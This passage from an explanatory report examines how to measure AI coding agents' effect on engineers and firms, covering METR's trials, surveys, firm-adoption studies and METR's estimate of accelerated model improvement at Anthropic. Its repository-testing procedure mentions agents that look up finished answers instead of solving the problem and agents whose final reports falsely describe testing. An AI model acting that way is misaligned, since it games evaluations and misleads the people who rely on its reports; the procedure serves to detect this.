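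The result is impressive for Fable 5 because redesigning a system is much closer to a senior engineer's work than repairing five lines, but it comes from one attempt at one task. Because Every used the two human solutions to set the rubric's scale, high human scores were likely from the start. After the same opening request, Every gave the models different instructions. For example, it told Fable 5 to check each of its design principles against the code and tests, and told GPT-5.5 to carry out another model's plan. A fairer comparison would use new tasks, new engineers and identical instructions.

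### Testing an agent on one's own repository

A team can avoid several of these problems by testing an agent on jobs the team has already finished, and thirty are enough to start. The team's private code is less likely to have appeared in the model's training data, and its reviewers know what they would accept.

1. Take the last 30 completed jobs of the kind the agent would do, without leaving out dull or awkward ones. Include requests that ended with someone deciding not to change the code.
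2. Restore the codebase to its state before each job. Remove the later history and block access to the finished work, since agents sometimes look for answers instead of solving the problem. Give the agent the original request, even if it was vague.
3. Before running the agent, write down three to six things that would make a reviewer refuse the result. Include hazards that the agent should mention and existing features that it should reuse.
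4. Run each job three times with the tools and budget the agent would normally have. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models are two to three times as likely to succeed in one of three attempts as in all three, so a single run can be badly misleading.
5. Mix the agent's changes with some by colleagues, hide the names and have the usual reviewers judge them. Record how many they would merge unchanged, and how long each review takes, because reviewing can limit how much of the agent's work the team can use.
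6. Send the reviewers' comments back to the agent once and review the new version. Report the results before and after this revision separately.
7. Compare the agent's final report with what it actually did. Count a false statement about testing as a failure, even if the code works.

With 30 jobs and three attempts at each, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 to 18 points. That precision is enough to tell an agent that usually succeeds from one that usually fails, but not to choose between two agents whose results are five points apart. Adding jobs would narrow the interval more reliably than adding attempts at the same jobs.

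## Measuring whether AI makes skilled engineers faster

Scores on FrontierCode or sudo L7 don't measure whether skilled people get more done with AI, because that also depends on how long it takes to write requests and to check and repair the results. An agent that fails half its attempts can still save an engineer time if the failures are easy to spot and repair, and one that usually succeeds can waste time if each request takes an hour to write and each result takes another to check. The most direct way to measure the effect is a randomized trial.

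### How to run such a trial

METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a procedure that other teams could copy:

1. Each developer lists real jobs from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and splits up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecasts how long each job would take with AI and without it.
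3. A simulated coin flip assigns each job to "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed".
4. The developer does the work, usually while recording the screen, and submits it for review as a pull request.
5. The developer reports the total time, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

The jobs have to be defined before the coin flip because AI can change how much code people write and how they divide up their work. Earlier workplace studies had found gains of 14 to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. A developer could raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one pull request into three, without doing anything more useful. Assigning jobs instead of people to the two conditions also means every developer works under both, so a few unusually fast developers can't make one condition look better.

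The result is a percentage change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The corresponding speed ratio is 1/(1 + *S*). Halving the time makes someone twice as fast, and a 20% cut in time makes them 25% faster. Researchers often call that 20% cut a "20% speedup", so a "speedup" in a headline could mean either the cut in time or the increase in speed.

### The early-2025 trial

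In a METR study, sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for the tasks in the AI group being slightly harder by chance, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI, and developers used none on about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks in the recordings that the researchers labelled.

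The developers believed that AI had made them faster. Before the trial they predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the study predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell longer tasks from shorter ones even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

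The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One is that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Another is that they knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best.

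The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This makes it less likely that inexperience with the tools caused the slowdown, but these comparisons involve too few people to rule that out.

The setting was a hard one for AI. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI were 56% faster at writing a simple web server, a standard exercise that the model had probably seen many times in training. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Their 19% figure also comes from models that are now several generations old, so it is not evidence about today's tools. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is less dated, because it concerns how well people judge their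 own speed.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The developers completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Speed compared with no AI | 95% interval for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | +19% | 0.84 times | 0.72 to 0.98 |
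| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | 1.22 times | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | 1.04 times | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both intervals in the follow-up include 1, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers' estimate is far from the original one, which suggests a real change. But METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to the size of any gain, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing.

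More developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing, but METR thinks they refused mainly because they expected more from AI.

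A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose developers withhold 30% of their tasks, AI would halve the time those tasks take, and the trial finds a 4% saving on the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true average change is

0.7 × (−4%) + 0.3 × (−50%) = −17.8%

A trial would then produce an estimate that developers are 1.04 times as fast with AI when the true figure is 1.22. If each withheld task would take twice as long without AI as each of the other tasks, AI would save about 25% of the total time, making developers 1.34 times as fast. The 30% in this example is an assumption. METR knows roughly what share of developers withheld tasks, but not what share of their tasks they withheld.

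An outside reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated from the tasks developers did submit that AI cut the time by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour. TFD arrived at a cut of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a large effect, but the true effect could be larger still. If a developer withholds a twenty-hour job that AI can do in two, the data miss a saving of 90%, and we can't tell from the submitted tasks how common such jobs are.

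Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that prohibited AI. If AI halves the time for every task, and each condition gets one task that would take ten hours without AI and one that would take two, the tasks done with AI take five hours and one hour, an average of three. If the developer abandons the ten-hour task when working without AI, the average for that condition is two hours, and AI appears to make the work take 50% longer. Adjusting for the forecasts helps, but not when developers abandon tasks that turn out to be harder than they expected.

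Running several agents at once made even the finished tasks hard to time. If an engineer uses three agents to finish three tasks in the same hour and records an hour for each, the recorded total is three hours. Recording only the time the engineer spent on each task would be more accurate, but people who switch between tasks all day can't easily keep track of that.

Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is, but one makes it look more useful. *Cyborg evals*, a LessWrong essay, argues that engineers who are used to AI now work more slowly without it than engineers did before language models. Suppose a job used to take eight hours, and the same engineer now needs ten without AI and six with it. A trial would find a 40% saving, although the job takes only 25% less time than it once did. The 40% figure is the right one for predicting what would happen if a company cancelled its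 AI subscriptions now, and the 25% figure for measuring how much the company has gained since 2022.

There is some evidence that relying on AI can hold back people's skills. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 developers, found that AI help lowered their scores on a comprehension test, except when they used it for explanations instead of having it do the work for them.

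### Giving everyone AI

METR has considered several other designs. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials would persuade more people to accept tasks without AI. If METR randomly assigned developers instead of tasks, developers would have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but they could still refuse to join, and differences between them would make the result less precise. METR could also set the tasks itself, so that participants couldn't choose what to submit.

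METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Bravansky and Mahamud published on November 30, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on new data). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed ratio of 1.8.

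Everyone gets an AI model in this design, so people have much less reason to refuse. But the 1.8 measures the advantage of one model over another, not over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, Fable 5's speedup over working alone would be less than 1.8. The task also has a definite score that an agent can check after every change, and models are strongest at this kind of work. The result is good evidence that recent models have become more useful for such work, though one task can't show how much faster AI makes engineers across a normal week.

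### Speed and value

Because trials have become difficult to run, researchers often ask people how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, the median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording of the question.

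These answers can both be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) illustrated the difference in an earlier note with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

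There are two ways to calculate the gain in speed. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, which is 1.33 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, which is 1.5 times as fast. In general, if *t*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub> are the times for one item of each kind before and after AI, and *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of items people choose to do,

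uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> / Σ *t*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub>

uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> / Σ *t*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>

The increase in value normally lies between the results of the two formulas. The first leaves out the benefit of moving time to work that AI has made faster. The second counts that work as though it had been worth the time it would have taken without AI. In METR's example, the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so producing more of only one of them brings diminishing returns. Value then rises from 4 to √32, a factor of 1.41.

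| | AI cuts a pull request from 1 hour to ½ | AI cuts a pull request from 5 hours to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

As AI gets better at some tasks, the three measures differ more. In an example from the survey report, a researcher spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's speed ratio is at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if nobody needed the website. METR calls jobs like this "Cadillac tasks" when people do them only because AI has made them quick.

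The ordering in the table assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in the first trial didn't know this. Someone who keeps using AI for tasks it slows down could create less value than before while feeling more productive.

### Why self-reports mislead

To estimate how much time AI saved on a task, people have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. They usually can't check that guess, because hardly anyone does the same task twice. Some developers in the first trial also found that work took less effort with AI, and people can easily mistake easier work for faster work. A question such as "How much more productive are you?" is also ambiguous, because some people will think of the tasks they did before using AI and others of the tasks they do now.

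To reduce this confusion, METR asked survey respondents about value in three ways. One question was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The answers were broadly consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had already increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups did different work, so the estimate of 1.3 could still be right.

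The highest answers look less reliable. Seven people gave at least two estimates of 10 times or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. The sample also wasn't representative, because METR recruited partly through its staff's contacts and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

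The survey is better evidence that many technical workers find AI valuable than it is of any particular speedup. One way to correct its answers is to use the error in the first trial, where developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast but were actually 0.84 times as fast. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing the survey's threefold speed by 1.5 gives 2. This correction is uncertain because the trial had only 16 participants, who used tools from early 2025, and METR knows of no other study that compares people's estimates with a trial of the same people.

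### Surveys inside Anthropic

Anthropic has used staff surveys to judge whether its models speed up its own research, a question that matters for both its safety assessments and its marketing. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x among employees who used the model heavily. In comments that wunan reproduced on LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk suspected these figures were inflated. The survey had fewer than 20 respondents, and a mean so far above the median suggests that a few very high answers raised it considerably. For example, if nine people answered 2 and one answered 13, the median would be 2 and the mean 3.1.

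METR also criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", and with fewer than 20 people surveyed, each response was more than 5% of the total. METR still agreed with the report that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but based its view on other evidence, including its own tests.

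The next poll, for Claude Mythos Preview, was larger. This was the Slack poll of 130 people behind the fourfold gain in output described earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that Anthropic didn't explain what the figure meant or publish details of the survey. Redwood distinguishes several possible meanings:

- Without AI, the company would need everyone to work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings, to be equally productive.
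- Without AI, it would need four times as many similar employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first is a much stronger claim than the others. Four times as many people can't necessarily do a project in a quarter of the time, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones and people need to coordinate. The third is METR's uplift on new tasks, which Cadillac tasks can inflate. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's gain in the first sense was about 1.55 times. Redwood said that if the gain had really been 4 times, its forecast of the time until AI could automate coding would have dropped from about four years to 1.3 years.

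In July Thomas Kwa argued for a higher number, using the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic. Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The argument, which METR's *Notes* summarises, has the advantage of using what people did instead of what they remember, but it depends on how much the additional code is worth. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but they still took longer to finish.

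METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, survey more people, and include managers, who may be more detached than the people using the tools. Surveys can also be combined with other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used them alongside internal performance data. It also used interviews with about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

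Even an accurate measure of one engineer's gain can overstate the gain to the employer, as in the example of the payments company. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that AI raised coding productivity, but that only part of the gain reached the firms' software output because code written with agents took longer to review.

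## Following faster work through to what firms and laboratories produce

A software firm earns nothing from code that is still waiting for review, so to see whether AI raises what firms produce, researchers have to count finished work. They also have to estimate how much the same firms would have finished without AI. Few companies would let a researcher decide at random whether all their engineers may use AI for a year, so the main studies rely on differences in when firms and developers started using it.

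### Firms that adopted AI at different times

Chen and Stratton followed their 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The records cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings. They used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that have adopted AI with the change over the same months at firms that haven't yet.

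Suppose engineers at one firm submit 100 pull requests a month before they get agents and 130 afterwards, a rise of 30%. Over the same period, a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 107. The second firm's 7% rise is an estimate of how much the first firm's pull requests would have increased without agents, so the estimated effect of the agents is 23 percentage points.

This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It would overstate the effect if firms tended to buy agents just as they were starting to grow faster. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long it takes to complete security checks, legal approval and small trials, which has little to do with its growth.

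| | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No clear rise | No clear rise |

The assistants suggest code or answer questions while an engineer works. Of the three coding effects, only the one on commits was statistically significant for assistants, while all three were significant for agents. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work, once the code was in use. They also counted "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

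The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, which is well below the 30% increase in lines of code. But "no clear rise" could still mean an increase of 5 or 10%, and a 10% increase would be worth as much as adding ten engineers to a team of a hundred.

The count would also miss a gain if engineers used AI to take on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked this by using machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average prediction didn't change. They attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision.

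They found no clear effect on jobs either. The data rule out agents reducing a firm's total employment by more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so agents could have cut one engineering job in eight at these firms without the study detecting it.

### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows individual developers instead of firms. It combines public activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with Microsoft's private records of who used its AI tools. The sample has more than 100,000 developers and covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that work alone and hand back a pull request.

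They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made an unreliable comparison, because many of them probably used AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the matched developers.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a developer | Agents working alone |
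|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable |

A release is a packaged version of a program that people can install. The agents working alone could not publish releases, so there is no release figure for them.

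Press reports give different figures for releases because they use different parts of this table. Quartz (2026) reported a 20% rise, which is the effect of agents working alongside a developer. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gave 30%, which adds the 10% for autocomplete. Adding the effects of all three tools gives the study's headline figure of 180% more commits. Adding them this way combines results from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with results from people who adopted agents in 2025, and assumes that someone who uses every tool gets the full benefit of each.

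The estimates also varied by agent. Developers who adopted Claude Code made 29% more releases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 41%. The estimates for GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues caution that Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers, so the difference may not come from the tools.

People often adopt a tool when they are about to start a lot of work, which could make any tool look effective. To gauge this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI program for packaging software. Commits by Docker adopters settled 23% above the comparison group's, compared with 109% for agent adopters. Timing may therefore explain some of the agents' apparent effect, but probably not most of it.

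The percentages also give every developer equal weight, however little code they write. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. An employer with experienced full-time staff should expect a gain closer to 62%.

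Releases are an imperfect measure of output too. A team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as many features into each one without changing its release count. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at whether people were using more new software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from about 79% to 86%.

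Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may go unnoticed among so many others. The data can't separate these explanations. They also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which many professional engineers work on.

### Why much more code can add so little

The payments company in the first example had a fixed number of hours for review, so any code beyond what could be reviewed in that time was useless. Real firms have a little more flexibility. For example, an engineer can skim a simple change, and a well-written change may need less checking. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and when it is above one, enough of either input can replace the other entirely.

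Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the work that AI speeds up and the human work that follows it. If AI multiplies the first input by *A* and the human input stays the same, output is multiplied by

[*wA*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *w*)]<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *σ* is the elasticity and *w* is the weight of the AI-assisted input. With an elasticity of 0.25, *r* is −3.

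Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and the AI-assisted one rises 2.8-fold, matching the 180% rise in commits. Then *A*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.046, and output is multiplied by (0.5 × 0.046 + 0.5)<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 1.24, a gain of 24%. If the AI-assisted input becomes unlimited, *A*<sup>−3</sup> falls to zero and output is multiplied by 0.5<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 1.26, so the gain cannot exceed 26%.

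Equal weights make the arithmetic simple, but Demirer and colleagues' own estimate of *w* is 0.75. That raises the gain to 52% and the limit to 59%. However, they apply the formula five times, because lines of code have to become files, then commits, then pull requests, then projects, then releases. Each step needs more human work and loses part of the gain. They estimated both numbers from autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. Starting from its 228% rise in lines, the formula gives these results:

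| | Calculated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

The model fits well, but the researchers chose two numbers to match only five results, and they describe it as highly stylised. With these numbers, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only a little over 9%, because autocomplete has already brought nearly all of the possible gain.

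Agents that worked alongside developers raised releases by 20%, about twice this limit. If the model is roughly right, they must have helped with later work, such as preparing changes for review, as well as writing code. A tool that saves a little time near the end of the process can raise releases more than one that saves a lot at the beginning.

The limits also hold only if people don't change how they divide their time, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In the example with equal weights, suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 reviewing it, and AI makes the writing 2.8 times as productive. If the engineer keeps the same split, output rises by 24%. Output rises most, by 52%, if the engineer switches to about 12.6 hours of writing and 27.4 of reviewing. If writing took no time and the engineer reviewed for all 40 hours, output would be about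 two and a half times the original level. A firm that moves people from writing to reviewing can therefore gain much more than one that asks everyone to write more.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

One company, which makes customer-support software, dealt with review another way, by giving much of it to AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The company put no limit on how much engineers could spend on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers.

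The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI, which is their main estimate. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are confident that AI raised the number of pull requests but much less sure by how much.

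The engineers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller changes. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the additional pull requests contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The rise also followed each developer's adoption of AI, and little changed when the company announced its target.

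The share of pull requests that developers later reversed fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But engineers usually reverse a change because it causes an obvious problem soon after they merge it. They are less likely to reverse one that works but makes the program harder to maintain, and the company's data don't cover service failures or the long-term cost of repairs.

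Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level over the same months, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even so, $856 is small compared with an engineer's monthly pay.

Code review changed the most. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

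| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Agents may not be the only cause of the decline in human review. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became quicker, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened in projects where nobody used agents. The developers who worked with agents tested their code slightly more and wrote much longer descriptions of it.

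Some of the difference may also come from who uses agents most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in AI developers' public projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Contributors who ran fleets of agents got human review for fewer than 30% of their changes, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents.

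### How all three results can be true

The three studies measure output at different stages. The study by He and colleagues follows work only until a change is submitted or merged, and it had no data on finished tasks. Chen and Stratton count tasks whose code is in use, while Demirer and colleagues also measure releases and how many people use them. A firm could therefore merge twice as many changes and complete 10% more of its planned tasks, but publish new versions no more often than before.

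Even where the studies count the same thing, they define "using AI" differently. Chen and Stratton treat a firm as an adopter once it starts using agents, so their average includes engineers who never use them. Demirer and colleagues count only people who adopted a tool themselves. If 46% of a firm's engineers used agents and each of those submitted 50% more pull requests, the firm's average would rise by 23%, the effect that Chen and Stratton found.

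The company that doubled its pull requests was an unusually favourable place for AI. It encouraged everyone to use agents, paid whatever they cost and had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was only 12%, which He and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. That is closer to the result of METR's first trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on large, mature projects.

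The effect also grew over time. At this company, a developer's pull requests rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, but had roughly doubled after nine months. A study that stopped after three months would have shown a much smaller effect.

Researchers disagree about why the gain grows. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the main reason. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits levelled off over the following months, then rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Developers who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when its model did not change, showed no such rise.

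He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, which suggests that practice also helps. But they could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because both increased together. An invented model release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The distinction matters to a firm that hasn't started using AI, because it can catch up quickly by buying the newest model if better models explain most of the gain, but its engineers will need months if practice does.

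The most useful finding the studies share is that review became slower. Agents slowed it in Chen and Stratton's firms, and at the company with the doubling target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. That company kept its output rising by letting people review less of the code. A manager can check whether review is holding back a team by recording three dates for each job: when someone requests it, when the code is ready for review and when customers can use it. If the time from request to review shrinks while the time from review to release grows, faster coding will add little.

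### Whether Anthropic is improving its models faster

An AI laboratory's most important product is a better model, so its output can be measured by how quickly its models improve. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt to measure this from outside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

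METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Possible reasons for the lower figure, according to METR, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's best overall estimate is that progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

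These figures apply to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks contain. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more of the company's tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. METR says it is uncertain how far the improvement extends to ordinary work.

Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI caused it. A company can also speed up by using more computing, hiring more researchers or finding an unusually good idea. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capabilities had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers can produce that kind of advance.

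METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.3 of the extra 0.4.

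METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen early signs of it doing so. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgment. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because Anthropic said it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might read it differently.

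There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't publish. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR depends on companies for this kind of access and says criticising redactions could affect whether it is given access again. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving models and making them safe.

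### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers can do. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument goes in steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on both the computing used to train it and the methods its developers have invented. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
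2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing stays on its old path, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To make it two to three times as fast, labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so researchers need more and more labour to keep up the faster pace. After several months, the necessary gain might be about tenfold.

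The tenfold figure means each researcher would work as if they had ten days for every day that passed. Cotra calls it very uncertain, though it is close to the gain of about 12 times that some Anthropic staff have informally reported.

The square root in the second step assumes that labour and computing have an elasticity of substitution of one. If it were 0.25, as in the software study, and the two inputs had equal weights, unlimited labour could speed up discovery by only 26%. With those weights, the elasticity must be above 0.5 for a finite amount of labour to double the rate. If METR is right about Anthropic, researchers may be able to make up for limited computing much more easily than engineers can make up for limited review. AI might also be helping researchers learn more from each experiment, which would ease the shortage of computing. If neither is true, AI probably explains less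 of the acceleration than METR thinks.

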